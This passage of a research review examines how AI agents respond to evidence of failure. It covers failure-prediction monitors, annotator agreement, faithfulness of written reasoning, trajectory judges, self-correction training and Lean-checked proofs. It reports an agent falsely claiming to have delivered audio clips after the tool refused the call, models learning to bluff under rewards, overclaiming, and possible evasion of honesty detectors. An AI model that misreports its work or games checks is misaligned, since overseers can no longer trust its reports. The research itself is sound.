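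Comparing different agents on one task can also mislead, because stronger agents may work differently. It is cleaner to compare repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) did in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, an agent attempts two bugs ten times each, fixing one nine times and the other once. A program that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. On the measure Advani used for detectors, this program scores 90% across all 20 runs but only 50%, the same as guessing, within either task.

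The researchers then tested real monitors designed to predict failure from the early part of a run. These scored only 50% to 55% within a task, although they predicted failure better later in the run.

A habit can also look like a cause of failure even if it is just as common in successful runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. Someone who read only the failed runs might have blamed the retries.

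### How well annotators agree

Most of these studies use a language model to label the trajectories and people to check a sample of the labels. The percentage of labels on which two annotators agree can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In one test in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a person passed 90 of 100 runs and a model agreed with 77 of the person's verdicts. A model that passed everything without reading it would have agreed with 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

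kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The model in this test had a kappa of 0.14. Three of the studies that bear most directly on how agents treat evidence report these figures:

| Study | What the annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Whether a model's labels were correct (between people) | 92.6% | 0.07 |
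| *FEATUREARC* | Whether an agent had checked its reason for dismissing a failure | 41 of 44 | not given |
| Kraishan | Whether an agent treated a result as a problem | 85.9% | 0.69 |
| Kraishan | Whether it ignored, acknowledged or explained away the result | not given | 0.47 |

The first row has high agreement but a kappa close to zero. The experts in that study reviewed the model's labels on 25 runs and agreed with them 95.7% of the time. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, which is barely above chance, because two people who each approve 96% of labels at random will agree about 92% of the time. The experts rarely objected to the same labels. One rejected 13% of the arrows in the model's graphs and another rejected 0.2%. The team prefers an adjusted kappa of 0.853, but this version sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the labels are, so it only restates the 92.6% on a different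 scale.

A bigger problem is that ignored evidence appears in these graphs as a missing arrow, and the experts apparently reviewed only the labels and arrows the model had produced. Several annotation rules could cause arrows to go missing. The model was told to leave out uncertain links. It also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a much later conclusion. And the rules allowed arrows from a result to a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not to the agent's next test or its final answer. An agent that reads a file name in one result and uses it in its next command, without comment, would count as having ignored the result. This may be another reason for the very high rate on workflow tasks, where one step's output often feeds directly into the next.

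In *FEATUREARC*, agents had checked their reason for dismissing a failure in only 7% of cases. An annotator who always answered "not checked" would therefore be right about 93% of the time, which matches the agreement rate in the table. The finding probably holds anyway, because whether a log contains a particular test run leaves little room for interpretation.

Deciding whether an agent explained a result away takes more judgment. Kraishan labelled 100 runs by hand and compared the labels with a model's. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, Kraishan's label was that the agent had only acknowledged the problem, and the model's was that the agent had explained it away. Kraishan then merged the two categories and based no claims on the difference. Other counts of "explaining away" deserve the same caution unless their authors show that annotators can recognise it.

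Wang and colleagues similarly separated the 41 runs where agents never mentioned the evidence from the 19 where they acknowledged it. A single copy of Claude labelled each run, and the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with these labels. It does compare Claude's labels for where the error began with human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs.

Labels for the general kind of activity can be unreliable too. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labeled the same 56 steps for activities such as planning and reasoning, and their kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. *ClawTrack* (2026) achieved much higher agreement by giving people and a model the same written criteria for each task. The kappa was 0.85 between the model and human experts, close to the 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on how well agents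 had verified their results, since people differ over how much verification is enough.

### What written reasoning reveals about belief

Even perfect agreement between annotators would only establish what the agent wrote. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues that exposed unfaithful reasoning through contradictory answers. A model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so the reasons it writes for the two answers can't both be sound.

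In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when reasoning models settle on an answer. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. They also forced early answers, as Datta and colleagues did, and had a second model judge whether the text so far pointed to an answer. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could tell what it would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. They then improved together for DeepSeek-R1, while for GPT-OSS-120B a gap remained, though smaller than on the recall questions.

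A model can therefore write as if it were still weighing the evidence after it has settled on an answer. Backtracking seems a better sign of real doubt. Phrases that marked backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change of belief, though not reliably at the same point in the response.

Agents' decisions to call tools can also come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted these decisions from a model's activations, in some cases before it had written anything. They then altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision. This changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice, so someone reading the trajectory would think the agent had reasoned its way to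 it.

In other tasks, the agent's written reasoning clearly does drive its actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small Qwen models a simulated file system in which some files were locked. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. Occasionally a background job switched a file's lock and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it reasoned before each command, and in 23% when it didn't. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock in the opposite state, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

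These results are compatible if models rely on written reasoning mainly when they need it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it. If so, a trajectory is better evidence of what a model believes on a task like tracking locks than on a question it can answer from memory.

Models also differ in how much they write about what they are doing. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source text. When they didn't, Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o usually departed from it without comment. Both outputs had the same fault, but a trajectory study would classify Claude as explaining the evidence away and GPT-4o as never mentioning it. Differences between models in these categories may therefore reflect their writing habits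 as much as their treatment of evidence.

### Judging only the outcome

Researchers can avoid interpreting an agent's reasoning by grading only the result, but a good result can come from a bad process. Zhao and colleagues cite AgentLens, a study that found many coding runs succeeded through brittle trial and error. Models that judge only outcomes can also appear to detect faults they cannot observe.

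Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled requests correctly, and a program then made copies of its runs with one planted fault in each. In one kind of fault, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, so its final reply is identical to the one in the correct run. Three other kinds of fault also leave the reply unchanged. A judge model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, because it objected to many refunds whatever the agent had done. The difference is what counts:

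discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

This judge could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model the whole trajectory and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model given the same instruction flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the full test, including every correct one, so its 99% detection rate is not evidence that it could distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

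The judge that checked each step was poor at checking the reply itself. The program created another kind of fault by adding an invented claim to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four invented claims every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. Showing a judge the whole trajectory therefore doesn't ensure that it will compare the agent's reply with the log.

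### What a sound study needs

A sound study would include both successful and failed runs, preferably by the same agent on the same tasks. It would also include matching runs without a contradiction, because agents change course for many reasons and report problems even when nothing is wrong. They did so in more than a quarter of Kraishan's fault-free runs. Finally, it would use evidence of known strength, so that researchers can judge how much the agent should have revised its conclusion.

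Mouseli and Moayedi came close to this in another experiment with the locked files. They chose moments when the agent's latest note about a file's lock was correct, then continued the run in two ways. In one version, the background job announced that it had switched that file's lock, which made the note certainly wrong. In the other, there was no announcement. They measured how much the announcement changed the agent's tendency to move the file, on a scale where 1 means the agent always adjusted correctly and 0 means no net response. With its notes in view, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it acted without reasoning and 0.33 when it reasoned first. Without the second version, an agent that was never going to move the file would have seemed responsive when it left the newly locked file alone.

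Most evidence that agents encounter is less conclusive than this. Researchers could plant failures of tests with known error rates and tell the agent those rates. In the shop example, one test's failure should lower the agent's confidence from 90% to 36%, while another's should leave it unchanged. If the agent withdraws its fix equally often after both failures, it is reacting to failure messages and not weighing the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues similarly varied the strength of evidence by stating an adviser's accuracy, but their models answered single questions and used no tools.

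Results from planted errors still have to be compared with results from ordinary runs. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk itself, 13 of its 60 runs broke a rule or ended wrongly, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of these 13.

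## What makes agents revise: prompts, training and enforced checks

The five views imply different remedies. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train better reasoning into the model. On Huang and colleagues' view, the agent needs outside feedback, which the harness has to deliver. On Kraishan's view, the harness should flag results that look wrong. If agents judge correctly but then fail to act, the harness can act for them, as the enforced stopping rule did. If agents trust tools too much, they need a way to judge a tool's reliability, which could come from training or from a program outside the model.

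If the weakness lies in the model, training should help the model recover even with tools it has never used, and changing the harness should make little difference. If the weakness lies in the harness, a better harness should help even without retraining the model.

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but their effects are uneven. One of the falsification prompts helped thinking models on the number task but made the other models worse at it. When the search tool was broken, two of four open models often ignored an explicit stopping rule in their prompt.

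### Rewarding a second attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a model to revise its answers. The model answered a problem, read a prompt warning that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. During training, a program scored the attempts against an answer key, but the model had no such help in the final tests.

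Rewarding a model for a correct second answer may not teach it to revise, because it can earn the same reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. This happened with standard reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answers much. Training the model to imitate examples of revision had a similar result. In one version, it scored 55.0% on both attempts and never corrected a wrong answer.

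The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so the model can't raise its reward by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If α is 2, the rewards are as follows, excluding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

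| First answer, second answer | Score for both answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right, right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

First answers also became more accurate, so there is no sign that the model exploited this bonus by getting them wrong on purpose. The next table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, as percentages of all problems.

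| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine prompts, no training | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. So on maths, the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, and different prompts had already achieved much of that without training.

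Gemini 1.0 Pro improved more at repair when it trained on programming problems. After SCoRe training on one set, it turned wrong programs into right ones on 15.2% of problems in a different set, up from 7.9%. Models can therefore learn some unaided self-correction, and this ability can carry over to new problems of the same kind. They still need outside feedback, but they get it during training.

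### Training recovery from tool errors

SCoRe's second attempt brings no new evidence, whereas an agent usually gets an error message. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails equally badly, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn these failures into new exercises:

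1. The model attempts a tool call eight times and learns from the comparison as usual.
2. A program picks out the failed calls and attaches an error message to each. If the format was fine but the content was wrong, another model, which can see the correct call, writes a realistic message.
3. The trained model starts again from the failed call and its message, makes several attempts to recover, and learns from comparing those.

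The messages are meant not to reveal the answer, though one of the team's examples states the correct value of a parameter. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates. The team modelled its training tools on the BFCL benchmark, and the other benchmarks are simulated customer-service tasks with different tools. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that includes no special training in recovery.

| Percent of tasks | BFCL | TAU retail | TAU airline | TAU2 retail | TAU2 airline | TAU2 telecom |
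|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.75 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 42.75 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 44.88 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 39.5 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Fission-GRPO | 46.75 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 55.0 |

On BFCL, the agent recovered from errors 5.7 percentage points more often with the new method than with ordinary GRPO. Overall success fell to 44.00% when one generic message replaced the specific ones, so most of the four-point gain over GRPO depended on the agent being told what had gone wrong.

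The gains mostly carried over to the five customer-service settings, where Fission-GRPO averaged 43%, compared with 37% for Dr.GRPO and 36% for GRPO, although Dr.GRPO did better in two of them. In one file-handling task, the untrained model kept repeating an invalid command, the GRPO model invented a parameter, and the Fission-GRPO model searched for the missing file before trying again. But every recovery exercise included an error message, so the training gives agents no practice at noticing silent failures, which Kraishan considers the main problem.

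In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) train an agent that works with images and documents to write a diagnosis before correcting itself. They take a correct step, alter it slightly, for example by moving the crop of an image, and run the altered step to get a real failure. GPT-4o then writes the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. The agent learns first by imitating these diagnoses and corrections, and then by reinforcement learning that rewards success and penalizes long diagnoses.

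| Percent of answers right | GTA (images) | GAIA (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on successful runs only | 53.85 | 16.97 |
| Imitating diagnoses and corrections | 58.59 | 19.03 |
| GRPO without diagnoses | 64.51 | 18.92 |
| ReGRPO | 67.66 | 23.35 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain on GTA, while the diagnoses matter more on GAIA. The trained agent also relies on its harness, where a fixed rule triggers a single diagnosis-and-repair step when a tool reports an error or returns nothing, or when the model's confidence in its action is below its average so far in the run.

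The confidence rule is supposed to catch silent failures. In the paper's example, a user asks how many calories are in a smoothie, the image tool describes the cutting board next to it, and low confidence triggers a repair. But the formula uses the probabilities of the words in the tool call, which the model wrote before it saw the description. The irrelevant description therefore can't have caused the low confidence, although the low confidence may have predicted trouble.

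### Rewarding honest reports

An agent should report a failure it can't repair, but training rewards may not encourage this. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which the agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool rejected the call. The agent admitted the failure in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. Both runs received the full reward because the grading program checked only the final state. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that graders may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits gaps, but does not test this.

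Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a program and answers either "buggy", with an input that exposes the bug, or "correct". A checker can confirm the bug, but the reward pays for "correct" without checking. Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the share of the model's proposed inputs that really expose one. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns p × r on average, so honesty should survive when

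p × r / b > 1

One model had a p of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. In seven experimental conditions, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, though some drifted that way at first. Most runs well below the threshold did end that way. The reward for honesty could also be too high. At three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

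A model can start below the threshold and still end up honest if it gets better at finding bugs quickly enough. This suggests starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On a logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained with the same final reward but without the larger early reward were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. In one setting where honesty collapsed, a simple probe could still read the right verdict from the model's internal state, so the model had learned to bluff without losing the information.

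By the same logic, rewarding an agent for reporting a failed test should be easier, because a program can compare the report with the log and p is close to 1. But too large a reward would teach agents to report failure when they could have finished the job. Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and short verdicts, and they tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on. It is therefore unclear whether the honesty would carry over to an agent's reports.

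Yang and colleagues, who built the detector that compares reports with logs, propose scoring the report separately from the task. They would also penalise excessive hedging, because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims can leave things out. They warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect detector, and nobody has tested whether such feedback improves honesty without slowing the work. A plain request may help in easy cases. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model told to leave the tests alone and report any that could not pass did so in all 12 runs of an impossible task.

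### Audits and carried uncertainty

A harness can make an agent audit its reasoning before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVER, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning in different styles. It then searches a varied selection of them for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. It edits only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults, then acts on the result.

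With Llama-3.1-8B, SAVER answered 43.7% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 38.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for a debate between copies of the model. Across six benchmarks, its margin over debate ranged from −0.2 to +0.9 points. The audit is meant to improve the reasoning, and it may do that more than it improves the answers. But the same model writes and audits the reasoning, so any fault it can't recognise will pass.

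Another approach is to keep track of doubt. An agent that writes "the tax order causes the bug" in step 3 may treat this as a fact by step 10. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, instead pass on a list of candidate answers with a weight for each, along with information from the model's internal state. A small trained program adjusts the weights when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

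new weight ∝ old weight × e^(adjustment for the evidence)

In the shop example, the agent might give the tax order a weight of 70%, a second copy of the calculation 20% and a rounding problem 10%. After it swaps the two steps, the total is still $110.00. Suppose this result has a probability of 90% if there is a second copy and 5% under either of the other explanations. The weights become 16%, 82% and 2%, so the agent would look for a second copy next. If it had kept only the tax order as an explanation, it would have had to come up with the second copy after the swap failed.

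LProp had the best answer scores in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, it scored 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for the best competing method. The language model stayed unchanged, so this supports a remedy outside the model, although the program still needs training and access to the model's internal state. However, the candidates are fixed at the start, so if the agent never listed the duplicate, the update could only move weight to a general "something else". The evidence in the experiments was also controlled and tidier than what an agent gets from its tools.

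### When a second reviewer adds little

Having another model, or the same model in a fresh session, review the work removes the agent's bias toward its own text. But a reviewer with the same information as the worker can make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues describe this problem with sampling, where several lines of reasoning often share an assumption and a majority vote confirms it.

Suppose a piece of work has a 90% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work. Now suppose three quarters of the errors come from something both the worker and the reviewer were told, such as a wrong tax rule. If the reviewer misses all of those errors and still approves 20% of the other wrong work, it approves 80% of wrong work overall.

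| Chance that the work is right | After one approval | After two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make independent mistakes | 98% | 99.5% |
| Three quarters of errors are shared | 91% | 91% |

In the second case, adding reviewers helps very little. A reviewer that opens the checkout page and places an order gets information the worker didn't have, and getting that information matters more than whether the reviewer is a different model.

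A fresh session can also go wrong if the harness cleans up the history first. Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents that had just saved a wrong value, had another model take over, and measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished items that the new model got right.

| What the new model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The history plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
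| The history plus a neutral note | 51% |
| The history unchanged | 50% |
| A falsified history in which the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The falsified history did harm even though it contained the correct value, possibly because it made the item look finished. In a second experiment, a false message that a database change had succeeded lowered task success to 28%, compared with 45% when the message truthfully reported failure. A harness that hides mistakes from a reviewer may therefore remove evidence the reviewer needs. The 66% result is harder to achieve in practice because a harness seldom has the correct value.

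### Checks that an agent cannot argue with

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects an invalid step regardless of how an agent justifies it, whereas an agent can explain away a failed software test.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, measured how often a model can repair a rejected step. A small model proposed up to eight next steps at each point in a proof. When Lean rejected one, a larger repair model received the step, the state of the proof and the error message, and had one chance to fix the step.

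| Why Lean rejected the step | Rejected steps | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| It made no progress | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| It used an unknown name | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| It tried a rewrite that failed | 16,141 | 4.7% |
| It used the wrong type of object | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| It left goals unsolved or ran out of time | 2,391 | 0.8% |
| All reasons, including others | 89,634 | 6.2% |

"Repaired" means that Lean accepted the new step, which may still not lead to a proof. The 5,543 repairs helped the system prove 83 new theorems, but it failed to prove six that it had proved without repairs, because repairs used up the time. It proved 38.7% of 1,990 theorems with one repair per step and 34.8% without. Allowing three repairs per step raised the rate only to 38.8%. Across all settings, the first repair accounted for 84–96% of the gain. Slips were easier to fix than errors that needed a new strategy. Similarly,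 coding agents in a failing run often kept repairing the wrong problem.

Repair still beat proposing more steps when both had the same time limit. But the repair model was larger than the model that proposed the steps, and Deng and colleagues didn't test it without the error messages, so some of the gain may come from having a better model. Wang, Chess and colleagues trained the repair model for *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), using 260,000 failed proofs with their error messages and corrections. Earlier collections consisted almost entirely of correct proofs, so they gave models few examples of correcting errors.

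Systems that revise whole proofs also benefit from Lean's feedback. In *OProver* (2026), removing this feedback lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 21.7% to 15.8% on olympiad problems, and from 9.0% to 5.7% on problems from the Putnam, a university competition. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found repeated revision to be the most important part of its agent, ahead of memory and search tools. According to *Compile to Compress* (2026), revision is efficient because Lean reduces many different failed proofs to a small set of error types. The model can work from the latest proof and its errors, without a long history of attempts.

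Feedback can't fix every initial draft. In *Prover Agent* (2025), sampling new proofs stopped helping after about 80 attempts, while revising the best of 50 or 100 drafts gave better results. With only one or ten initial drafts, 100 revisions still did worse than sampling alone.

Agents can also do much larger work under this kind of check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Any mistakes Claude made along the way could not remain in a proof that Lean accepted.

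### Why ordinary tasks are different

Most tasks have no check this decisive. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how tests used as rewards can pass wrong code and fail correct code. When this happens during training, the agent is rewarded for the wrong behaviour or punished for the right one.

Repetition makes the first fault worse. Suppose a harness won't let a coding agent stop until its test passes. Each new fix has a 10% chance of being right, and the test has the same error rates as in the shop example, so 95% of right fixes pass and 20% of wrong ones do. The chance that the fix is right when the agent finally stops is

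(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 35%

The agent revised after every failure, but the bug remains about two times in three. If the test rejected every wrong fix, as Lean rejects invalid proofs, every fix that passed would be correct. The calculation also overstates the test's reliability, because it assumes the agent never edits the test.

Even Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, a second agent reviews each accepted proof for cheating. For the shop, someone would first have to define exactly what "every discounted order is correct" means, including which pages calculate the total. Science is harder, because no program can certify that a sample contains lead or that a gene causes an effect, and a measurement can only make such claims more or less likely.

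### Model or harness

Ríos-García and colleagues attributed far more of the variance to the model than to the harness, but their variance analysis and their experiment with inherited steps each compared only two similar harnesses. Training studies show that a model's habits can change, though much of the gain comes from general training. On BFCL, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 14 points, and recovery exercises added another four points.

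Remedies outside the model may not carry over to new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested agents that leave the model unchanged and learn from failures by building up memories, skills or changes to the harness. The agents repaired tasks they had failed, but what they learned did not generalise to unseen tasks. The rest of the harness can also still matter when a check is decisive. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), a simple loop that returned Lean's output to the model had three times the budget of a fuller system but still did worse on one mathematical bound.

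The evidence favours enforcing checks in the harness when a program can recognise the failure. An enforced rule applies on every run, while a model may not apply a trained habit to an unfamiliar tool. The model matters more once the agent has to work out what the failure means. Lean rejected every invalid step that Deng and colleagues' system proposed, but the repair model fixed only one in 16 of them. In the shop example, a harness can block the agent from reporting success while the test fails, but the model has to work out why it fails.
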